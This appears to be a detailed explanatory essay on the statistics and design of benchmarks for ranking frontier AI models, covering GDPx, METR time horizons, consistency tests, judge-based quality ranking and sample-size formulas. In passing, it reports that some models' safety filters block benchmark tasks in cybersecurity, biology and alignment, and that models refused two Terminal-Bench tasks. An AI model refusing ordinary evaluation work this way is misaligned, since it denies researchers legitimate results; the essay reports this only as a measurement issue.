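A broad benchmark needs a rule for what to include. OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work, chooses occupations by economic sector. According to Epoch AI, it covers the five highest-earning, mainly digital occupations in each sector, for a total of 44 occupations and 1,320 tasks.

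In *GDPx*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call this kind of selection a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the strongest models are worth their price, not from the whole economy. They therefore think a benchmark meant to track frontier models should test those sectors. Their benchmark, also called GDPx, covers eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance, law and AI research. It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

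This is a reasonable choice for an investor or a developer, but it depends on a forecast about revenue, and it doesn't help a government office or an insurer pick a model. Breadth is also still needed, because the best model varied by field. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, GPT-6 Astra in materials science and AI research, and Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and software engineering.

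Those domain results rest on about 19 tasks each, since the benchmark in SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* has only 206 tasks in total. If each task is scored pass or fail, a domain score of 12% has a standard error of 7.5 points. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, so those two domains do not distinguish between them.

The overall ranking is also uncertain. At launch Claude led Gemini 4 Carbon by 12.0% to 10.9%, but the standard error of one score was up to 2.3 points. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that by late November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. They value the low scores for leaving room to separate future models. They also publish a second ranking that gives partial credit for incomplete work and leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where some models' safety filters block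 the tasks. They think either ranking could be called the correct one.

The choice of domains matters less when models that do well in one field also do well in others. The launch results give a rough check of this. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon finished in that order on both GDPx and the Intelligence Index, although the benchmarks' designers chose their subjects on different grounds. The choice made more difference lower in the rankings, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 tied at 32 points on the index, but DeepSeek scored 5.4% on GDPx and GLM 2.7%.

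## The case for measuring consistency, task length or quality instead

Designers of both hard and broad benchmarks look for problems that strong models get wrong. A test can also separate strong models on problems they can solve, by checking whether they are right every time, how long a task can get before they start to fail, or how good their correct answers are. These tests measure different things from a hard exam, so the model that ranks first on one may not be the one that solves the hardest problems.

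### Right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark that tests consistency on 544 problems most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling (the limit of its ability) and hide its floor (how dependably it handles elementary tasks).

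The problems come in 136 families, each with a seed problem and three variants. The variants change the seed's wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A seed had to test a single skill, be easy to explain and solve, and make a failure look absurd. At least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, also had to fail it at least once in four tries. The failure rates therefore overstate how often models get ordinary simple questions wrong.

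Kelly and colleagues score repeated tries in two ways. Pass@4 requires at least one success in four tries, while pass^4 requires four. They also apply both rules to whole families of problem variants. To do well on the strict family score, a model has to solve the variants correctly on repeated runs. If that means four tries at each of four problems, passing a family takes 16 correct answers.

The five best of the 18 models solved 96% to 98% of the problems on a single try, and all five scored 100% on the lenient family score. Their strict family scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The strict score can't be based on four correct answers per family, because a model that is wrong at most 4.5% of the time would then fail at most 18% of families, and the lowest-scoring of the five failed 19.5%.

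The strict score spreads the leaders over 12 points instead of two, but its chance errors are larger because it is based on 136 families instead of 544 problems. Under the simple formula, a gap between 96% and 98% on 544 problems is 1.9 standard errors, and a gap between 80.5% and 92.4% on 136 families is 2.9. The strict score therefore separates the leaders better, but the improvement is much smaller than the sixfold increase in the gap. This comparison is rough, since the variants in a family are related and the single-try scores may average several runs.

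The strict score also measures something narrower than its name implies. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. The ranking may therefore largely reflect how well models process images. A buyer who needs a model for contracts or code should look at the text problems separately.

Consistency tests can saturate too. GPT-6.2 Astra already scores above 92% on Humanity's First Exam, which leaves little room for higher scores. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company launched the exam with a three-week contest offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that frontier models still fail.

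### Why failures repeat

If attempts were independent, the chance of k successes in a row would be the single-attempt success rate raised to the power k. A model that is right 97% of the time would get five in a row right 86% of the time (0.97⁵), and one that is right 99% of the time would do so 95% of the time (0.99⁵). Requiring five successes in a row would therefore widen the gap between them from two percentage points to nine.

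As with tasks made of linked segments, a wider gap is not by itself stronger evidence. Suppose both models make five independent tries at each of 500 problems. The better one leads by about five standard errors whether the evaluator averages each model's 2,500 tries or counts only the problems it solved on all five, because the stricter rule increases the gap and its standard error by about the same factor.

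Repeated tries at a problem are not independent, because models tend to fail on the same problems each time. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) collected 50 answers to every problem in six benchmarks from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and split them into two halves. Problems' success rates in the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.85 on every benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the same pattern on longer tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and succeeded about half the time overall. If its tries were independent, it would succeed five times in a row on 3% of these tasks, but in fact it would do so on at least a third.

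The results of Humanity's First Exam fit this pattern. Sixteen independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being correct, would all be correct only 61% of the time, but the leading models averaged 86%.

Consistency is worth measuring separately because failures can cluster on the same problems. Models can have the same average but very different patterns of failure, as with the 6% scores on Riemann-Bench. At 97% accuracy, a model that always fails the same problems solves 97% of all problems on five out of five attempts, while one that fails at random does so for 86%. Retrying helps only if the failures are random.

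The strict family score combines two kinds of consistency that psychologists distinguish. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) explains that test-retest reliability is consistency across repeated runs of the same prompt, while parallel-forms reliability is consistency across versions that differ only in seemingly irrelevant details. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, for example by giving the same answer every time a question is repeated but a different one when it is rephrased.

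Wording can greatly affect results even on old, easy tests. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) rephrased problems from several benchmarks and gave them to 21 models. On GSM8K, the median model had an accuracy of 93.8% but scored only 77.8% on a stricter measure of reliability across wordings. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had solved in their original form. After rewording, it also solved 64% of the problems it had originally failed. Rewording can thus restore some of a saturated test's ability to tell models apart, provided that someone checks that every new version still has the same answer.

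### When 99.9% is worth paying for

A high benchmark score usually means that a model can solve difficult problems, but someone who automates a routine job needs a model that rarely fails at an easy one. The table shows how quickly small differences in the failure rate add up over repeated attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Success rate per try | Five in a row | 100 in a row | Failures in 10,000 tries |
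|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 86% | 5% | 300 |
| 99% | 95% | 37% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 10 |

Two models that score 99% and 99.9% are less than a point apart on an ordinary leaderboard, but a firm that processes 10,000 invoices a month would have to find and correct 100 mistakes with the first and 10 with the second. If a job has 100 steps and one failure ruins it, the 99% model would finish it about 37% of the time and the 99.9% model about 90% of the time.

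The gap matters little to someone who uses a model a few times a day and reads every answer. It also matters less where a program can easily check each result, because the user can rerun the failed cases. But rerunning only helps when failures are partly random, and a model that always misreads one supplier's invoices will misread them again.

Clustering also makes an average success rate less useful to any one user. A model that is right on 99% of a varied test may always succeed at one company's task and always fail at another's. A company that plans to run a single task thousands of times should therefore test the model on that task with its own inputs. Confirming a success rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent tries without a failure, far more than most benchmarks provide. The answer key must also have almost no errors, or its mistakes will outnumber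 the model's.

### METR's time horizons

A percentage score can't go above 100%, so it eventually stops showing progress. METR instead reports the length of task that a model can complete, which has no fixed maximum. First it estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times per task and fits a curve to the results:

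p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the agent's chance of completing it, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is called its 50% time horizon. The formula resembles the one in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability. The important difference is that difficulty comes from people's working times, not from other models' results.

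The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The horizon doesn't cover all two-hour jobs, because most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people who set the times were new to each project.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, and METR also publishes one for 80%. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes, so the 50% horizon is a poor guide to reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

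The scale is easier to understand than an ability estimate in arbitrary units, but equal steps on it do not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. It finds that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes, and that outside this range difficulty rises almost in a straight line with that logarithm. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

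The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Such an error moves all the models' horizons in the same direction, so it affects a claim such as "this model can do a day's work" more than it affects a ranking.

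The gap between tests and everyday work is a more serious problem for anyone who takes the hours literally. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from models' scores on a general capability index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These estimates are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements. But METR also warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

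### Running out of long tasks

Task length has no upper limit, but measuring long horizons accurately still requires long tasks. Most of the tasks behind METR's original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is close to the estimate of about five hours for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5.

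Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the time horizon test was nearly saturated and that it had become very hard to tell levels of ability apart in this range. Like other benchmarks, the test was short of hard problems. It had few very long tasks, and many of the human times for those tasks were guesses. In May, METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

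Adding long tasks takes a lot of skilled work because the scale is based on how long people take to complete each task. If METR wanted 100 tasks of 40 hours each, with three people attempting every task, that would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person, before any model was tested.

By November 2026, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's original chart, time horizons doubled every four months. At that rate, METR would have to double the length of its tasks three times a year to keep up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on public models, and its full title adds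 that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The open-ended tasks revealed weaknesses that the horizon doesn't capture. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models can still improve a lot on such tasks, but somebody has to judge the results, which takes much longer than running an automatic check.

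### Comparing the quality of correct answers

Quality is easiest to measure when it comes as a number. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A pass mark low enough for both groups to reach would have hidden this difference.

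One task can't show how far a lead extends to other work, however many people attempt it. METR still relies heavily on single tasks. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information Anthropic supplied in a questionnaire and an interview.

Most benchmarks don't measure time. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model judge could find differences between answers that an ordinary answer key marks as equal. For each of four old benchmarks, they chose eight strong models whose scores were too close to rank.

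SEAL works like a knockout tournament. For each problem, a judge model first ranks all eight answers roughly, so that the likely best ones don't meet in the first round. It then compares answers in pairs, using fixed principles and a checklist. After every round, another model call makes the checklist more specific. For example, one HumanEval problem requires code to check, among other things, that three numbers are all integers. The checklist at first had a vague item about details the tests don't cover. Later it had an item on whether the code rejects 3.0, which is a whole number but not stored as an integer.

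Chen and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, to measure how closely the resulting rankings matched those from a judge that compared every pair of answers.

| Benchmark | Agreement of SEAL with all-pairs judging | Agreement of original scores with all-pairs judging | Spread of SEAL's scores relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.95 | 0.43 | 2.1 times |
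| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.83 | −0.57 | 10.5 times |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.3 times |
| BFCL-v2 (function calling) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.8 times |

SEAL picked the same winner as all-pairs judging on all four benchmarks and needed 11.89 model calls per problem instead of 28. On HumanEval, that cut the estimated cost from about $174 to $59. Its results were also stable across four complete HumanEval runs, with an average correlation of 0.97 between runs.

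These figures show that SEAL is a cheaper way to get nearly the same ranking as a more thorough model judge, but not that either ranking is right. If the judge favors long answers, or answers written in its own style, both methods can share that bias and still agree perfectly. Repeating the tournament doesn't reveal the bias either.

Chen and colleagues point out that a wider spread of scores doesn't prove better judgement. When a judge ranked all eight answers at once, the GSM8K scores were spread 29 times as widely as under the original marking, but they agreed slightly less well with all-pairs judging than SEAL's scores did (a correlation of 0.81 versus 0.83). With eight models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation by that much. On BFCL-v2, SEAL's scores were closer together than the original ones.

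The negative value for GSM8K means that the judge tended to prefer models with slightly lower accuracy. With only eight nearly tied models, this could easily be chance. The judge may also be rewarding something other than arithmetic, such as clear explanations, which may be useful in a tutor but are irrelevant when a program only reads the final number.

The HumanEval example makes a better case for judging quality, because code that accepts 3.0 as an integer may fail later in real use. But a programmer could add a test for this, and then no judge would be needed. Where nobody can write such a test, the judge's ranking needs outside evidence, such as whether the higher-ranked models also do better on harder problems. The LASR Labs study of transcripts tested its pairwise judge this way.

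## How many problems it takes to separate two strong models

The number of problems a test needs depends mainly on how small a gap it should detect, whether it measures difficulty, consistency or quality. Statisticians usually fix two error rates in advance. If two models are equally strong, the chance of wrongly declaring a winner should be at most 5%. If one model really leads by the planned gap, the chance of detecting that lead, called the test's power, should be 80%.

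### Size against difficulty

Suppose two models would score p₁ and p₂ on the whole pool of similar problems, and each makes one try at every problem in the test. The number of problems needed is

n = 7.85 × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 standard errors limit false alarms and another 0.84 provide the 80% power. The formula treats the two models' results as unrelated, as if the models had taken different tests.

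| True scores | Gap | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 25 points | 55 |
| 50% and 60% | 10 points | 385 |
| 50% and 52% | 2 points | 9,800 |
| 90% and 95% | 5 points | 430 |
| 93% and 95% | 2 points | 2,200 |
| 98% and 99% | 1 point | 2,300 |

The same formula gives the smallest gap that a test of fixed size can detect. For the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, that gap is about 24 points when scores are near the middle of the scale. A real lead of ten points would be statistically significant only about one time in five.

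A harder test can be smaller only if it widens the gap between the models' scores enough. Suppose two models score 95% and 93% on one test and close to 50% on a harder one. Chance errors are larger near 50%, so if the gap stayed at two points, the harder test would need 9,800 problems instead of 2,200. The gap would have to grow to 4.2 points for the harder test to separate the models as well as an easy test of the same size.

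Item response theory predicts that the gap will grow by more than that, because problems matched to a model's ability carry more Fisher information. If the new problems are as steep as the old ones, the gap grows to about nine points and 490 problems are enough, less than a quarter of the original number. For 66 problems to be enough, they would also have to be 2.7 times as steep, so that the same difference in ability produced a gap of 24 points.

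### Error bars on small tests

These calculations assume that chance errors follow a bell curve, which is a good approximation on large tests but not on small ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how much this matters in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the bell curve.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 sets of results at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 problems). They then calculated confidence intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

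With 100 problems, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time, averaged over all success rates. It does worse when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. For a model with a true rate of 95%, it contains that rate only 88% of the time.

The ordinary confidence interval has zero width when a model scores 0% or 100%, and it can extend past 100% when the score is just below perfect. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

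One remedy they recommend is the Wilson interval, which keeps every true rate that would make the observed score reasonably likely. For x correct answers out of n, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, it runs from

( p + z²/2n − z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root. A model that solves 28 of 30 problems gets an ordinary interval of 84% to 102% and a Wilson interval of about 79% to 98%. For 30 out of 30 the Wilson interval is 89% to 100%. For a model that solves none of the 12 problems in MathArena's Apex set, it is 0% to 24%.

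The other remedy is a Bayesian method that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 28 out of 30, it gives practically the same interval as Wilson's method. It also gives the probability that one model is better than another, and it can allow for problems that come in groups. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made alternative for grouped problems that works on small tests. Their main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true success rates from the distribution the method assumes. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were still generally at least as reliable as the ordinary ones.

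Bowyer and colleagues decline to say how many problems are enough to make the ordinary interval safe, because the number depends on the case. There is little reason to look for a threshold, since the better methods require no extra work. These methods describe the uncertainty correctly but don't reduce it. After 28 correct answers out of 30, the Wilson interval is still 19 points wide.

### More runs or more problems

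The variance of a score (the square of its standard error) combines the chance in picking the problems with the chance in individual runs. With n problems and R runs of each, it is

Variance = ( V_problems + V_runs / R ) / n

V_problems measures how much the model's success rate varies from problem to problem, and V_runs measures how much its results vary between runs on the same problem. Adding problems reduces both parts of the error, but adding runs reduces only the part from V_runs.

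*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the two parts for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with five runs per problem. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so repeated runs had little variation to average out. Even an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%.

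Counting every run as a separate problem gives the wrong confidence interval. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% in 495 runs on 99 problems, and treating those runs as independent gives an interval 8.6 points wide. That is about half the correct width for its score on new problems of this kind (18.2 points) and about twice the correct width for its score on these 99 problems (4.1 points).

Riemann-Bench, with 25 problems and 100 runs of each per model, clearly illustrates the difference between these two purposes. At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6% and GPT-5.2 scored 2%. The standard error of that four-point gap due to chance differences between runs is at most 0.55 points, so the gap is more than seven standard errors. Garre and colleagues call their results "stable, reproducible measurements", and they are right about the claim that Gemini was better on these problems under those test conditions.

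The strength of the second claim, that Gemini was better on problems like these, depends on how its lead was spread across the 25 problems. Suppose Gemini always solved one problem that GPT-5.2 never solved, and the two did equally well on the other 24. That would produce the four-point gap, but its standard error, counting the choice of problems, would be 3.9 points. If such problems make up 4% of the pool, a new set of 25 would contain none of them 36% of the time. If Gemini instead had a small advantage on every problem, the second claim would be nearly as secure as the first. The published averages fit both cases.

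Sometimes the first claim, about these particular problems, is enough. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and of important open problems, where the goal is to solve those particular problems. Most benchmarks are meant to measure an underlying ability, so their error estimates should also account for the choice of problems. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for confidence intervals that reflect only the variation between runs. The best agents in that paper solved just under 65% of 89 tasks, and the choice of tasks alone could give such a score a standard error of about five points.

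Repeated runs can still be worth their price where problems are expensive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues work out the number of runs per problem that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

R = √( (V_runs / V_problems) × (cost of a problem / cost of a run) )

The first ratio was about 0.28 on their data, so five runs per problem are best when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a run. At that ratio, 100 runs would be best only if a problem cost about 36,000 times as much. The ratio could be much higher on a test where models succeed rarely and erratically. Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, mainly because one run isn't enough to measure the ratio.

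### Comparing models problem by problem

The calculations so far leave out the fact that two models on a leaderboard are normally tested on the same problems. If a set happens to contain many hard problems, both scores fall, and the gap between them changes much less than either score. A paired comparison uses this by counting only the problems on which the models disagree.

Suppose one model solves 950 of 1,000 problems and another solves 930. They both solve 912, only the first solves 38, and only the second solves 18. They disagree on 56 problems, and the standard error of the gap depends on that number:

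SE = √( d − g² ) / √n

Here d is the share of problems on which the two models disagree, 0.056, and g is the gap, 0.02. The standard error is 0.75 points, compared with 1.06 if the models' results were unrelated. Measured in standard errors, the two-point lead rises from 1.9, just short of significance, to 2.7. Detecting a gap of this size with 80% power would take about 1,100 problems instead of 2,200.

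This saving is typical. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, with one run each, the paired standard error of the gap is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Without pairing, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.4 times as large, so pairing roughly halves the number of problems needed.

It takes even fewer problems to separate two models that rarely disagree. The audit *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest detectable gap as about 2.80 × √(d/n), where d is the share of questions on which the models disagree and n is the number of questions. In one comparison, two video question-answering methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, 18 one way and 17 the other. The smallest gap it could detect was 8.3 points, so the finding of no significant difference is very weak evidence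 that the methods are equally good.

But close models also tend to have small gaps, so the improvement may not be enough to separate them. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages with 322 test items, found that its five best systems disagreed on only 3.6% of the items on average. Even so, the smallest detectable gap among them was 3.6 points at the stricter 1% significance level, and the largest actual gap was 2.8. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, two models that disagreed on a fifth of the tasks would need a gap of about 15 points to be told apart, which is much less than 24 but still larger than most gaps between leading models.

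Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. On HumanEval, the 164-problem programming test, Wang estimates that two typical models scoring about 50% need an 11-point gap to be significantly different. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Extra runs help more in a paired comparison than they do for one model's score, where even unlimited runs narrow the interval by at most 23%. Most of the error in a single score comes from differences in difficulty between problems. Pairing cancels much of that error, because the same problems are hard for models of similar strength, so chance in individual runs makes up more of what remains. How much the runs contribute also depends on how randomly a model answers. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, Wang found that the choice of problems contributed more error than the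 runs at a low randomness setting, but less at a high one. On a test like AutoformBench, where repeated runs nearly always gave the same result, extra runs would help little even with pairing.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example of detecting a three-point gap between two models. The example assumes a paired comparison and no variation between runs, both of which reduce the number of questions needed. It also assumes that each model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Miller gets 969 questions, but miscalculates the variance of the difference as 1/9. The correct value is 1/12, which gives about 730 questions. If each model answered each question only once, detecting the same gap would take about 3,600 questions, so a minimum of 1,000 is not excessive.

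Under the same assumptions, repeating the test helps only up to a point. On 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, going from one run to ten would reduce the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points to 7, but no number of runs would bring it below 5.7.

Even 500 problems and paired tests don't separate the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found that these agents scored between 76% and 80%, and that none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. The tests could detect gaps of about 6.3 percentage points, but the largest gap between neighbours in the ranking was 1.4. Detecting a gap that small would take about 10,000 tasks. Dong and colleagues suggest that leaderboards report groups of statistically indistinguishable agents instead of individual ranks.

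### Problems from the same source

A designer can easily reach 10,000 problems by writing a few templates and changing the names and numbers, but each new version adds little because a model that can solve one version can usually solve the others. Qiu (2026) measured this effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using GSM-Symbolic, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems built this way. Qiu gave a small mathematics model many different selections of 100 problems and recorded how much its score varied between selections. The typical variation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems were ten versions of each of ten templates.

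Survey statisticians have long had a formula for this. If each source contributes m problems, and ρ is the correlation between results on two problems from the same source, the variance grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

On GSM-Symbolic, ρ was 0.74. Using ten versions of each template therefore multiplies the variance by 7.7, which makes the 100 problems equivalent to about 13 independent ones. The measured increase was even larger, partly because the selections with 100 templates included so many of the 250 available that they varied unusually little.

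Past a certain point, adding more versions of each template helps very little. Qiu calculates that with 20 templates, going from five versions of each to ten would reduce the variation by only about 2%. By the formula, even 10,000 problems made from 20 templates would give only about as much information as 27 independent problems. That is fewer than the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, if those are independent. This favours small sets of individually written problems, because the number of independent problems in them is closer to the total.

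The penalty is much smaller when problems share only a general setting. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects, and the typical correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole set, and much of that loss came from differences in difficulty between the projects.

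Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for this correlation. On ten versions of each of ten templates, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 51% of the time. The usual correction estimates the correlation from the test itself, which fails when the test has very few sources. Qiu instead estimated it from earlier results and widened the intervals by the square root of the factor above. The widened intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time on the concentrated selections. On SWE-bench, the public results of three earlier agents were enough to predict the effect for a typical new one. Qiu's correction worked less well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 tries succeeds.

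### What a handful of problems can show

Small tests are adequate when the differences are very large, so *Beyond Benchmarks* uses MathArena's small proof-writing competitions to track the field's progress but not to rank models. The six-problem USA Mathematical Olympiad illustrates both points. The best model available before the 2025 competition scored just under 5% on it, and a year later GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 problems. The standard error of a score on six independent problems is at most about 20 points, so a rise of more than 90 points is unmistakable, even though the problems were different.

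Comparisons between models on the 2026 problems are much weaker. GPT-5.4 scored 95%, three points behind GPT-5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74%. Each of the six problems is worth almost 17 points, so one proof that suited GPT-5.4 could account for most of its 21-point lead over Gemini. Careful human marking makes each score more accurate, but it doesn't show how the models would score on a different six.

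Wang accepts that a single success on a very hard test can be convincing, since nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. But such a problem usually yields no information because every model fails, and once several models solve it occasionally, ordinary statistics apply again. Wang concludes that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, they will probably have to measure more than whether a model passes or fails each problem.

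Dong and colleagues tested this idea on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which a better solution earns a higher score. The official scores divided the ten best models into three distinct groups. When they scored each result only by whether the model had reached the level of the median human contestant, the same runs no longer separated any of the ten. Raising the threshold to the contest winner's level separated the newest models into two groups, but gave 89% of the earlier models a score of zero.

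Graded scores helped there because nearly half of the runs beat the median human, and pass-or-fail marking doesn't record by how much. But on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail marking already separated the leading models, and graded scores made their differences less clear because a few extreme results dominated. For the many tasks with no natural scale, the only ways to gain precision are more problems, more runs and paired comparison.

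## Choosing and retiring problems as models improve

Few benchmark makers can afford thousands of problems, so many run current models on a larger pool and use the results to choose a small set. Some drop the problems that every model solves, and others keep only those that no model solves. Either way, the scores fall and the test looks hard again, although the models' answers to the remaining problems have not changed.

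### Rules for keeping and dropping problems

The Terminal-Bench team counts a task as saturated when the latest models of every size in every family solve it five times out of five. The team removed eight tasks for version 4.0, but only two were saturated. Models refused to do two others, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

The refused tasks show that a problem can separate models for reasons other than ability. If one company's safety filter blocks a task and another's doesn't, the task will separate their models on every run because the companies' policies differ.

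CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, uses a similar rule for its hard subset. Seven frontier models solved the same 30 of the 70 problems in version 2 in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis scores models only on the other 40 for its Intelligence Index. This rule removes more than Terminal-Bench's does, because it removes a problem even if smaller models still fail it.

MathArena built its Apex set from problems that models failed to solve. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the team searched 2025 competitions for problems that looked too hard for models, and rewrote some proof problems so that they had a final answer. It then gave Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 four attempts each at every candidate problem. The 12 problems that the models failed to solve in all 16 attempts became Apex. Another 48, on which at least one attempt failed, became the Apex Shortlist.

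Other revisions combine several aims. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge and hallucination, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions and those in the public set, added new ones, and rewrote questions that were ambiguous or wrong. To make HLE-Diamond, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI refined Humanity's Last Exam and cut it from 2,500 questions to 1,000. Half of the remaining questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, so both count equally in the score.

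How hard a question is depends on which models are tested. In *ActuBench*, Schmidt (2026) had language models write and check actuarial exam questions, then tested 50 models on the 100 "empirically hardest" multiple-choice questions. An open model with 120 billion parameters answered 97% of them correctly, within one question of the top score. These questions can't rank the best models, though they may well be the hardest in the pool.

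### What pruning changes

On CritPt's 40-problem hard subset, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models still solve the 30 problems that Artificial Analysis left out, they would score about 84% and 78% on all 70. Removing those 30 problems widens the gap from 6 points to 11, but GPT-6 Astra leads by 4.4 problems in both cases.

As with linked tasks and strict consistency scores, the wider gap is no stronger as evidence, because its standard error grows almost as much as the gap does. Suppose one model solves 29 of the 40 problems, another solves 24, and their results differ on 13. In a paired comparison, the first model leads by 1.42 standard errors on the 40 problems and by 1.41 on all 70.

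A narrow gap on a large set can therefore be stronger evidence than a wide gap on a pruned one. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by four points, 68% to 64%. If the two models' results are treated as independent, that lead is 1.9 standard errors, while GPT-6 Astra's 11-point lead on CritPt is about 1.0. Repeating the runs and comparing the models question by question would reduce both standard errors somewhat.

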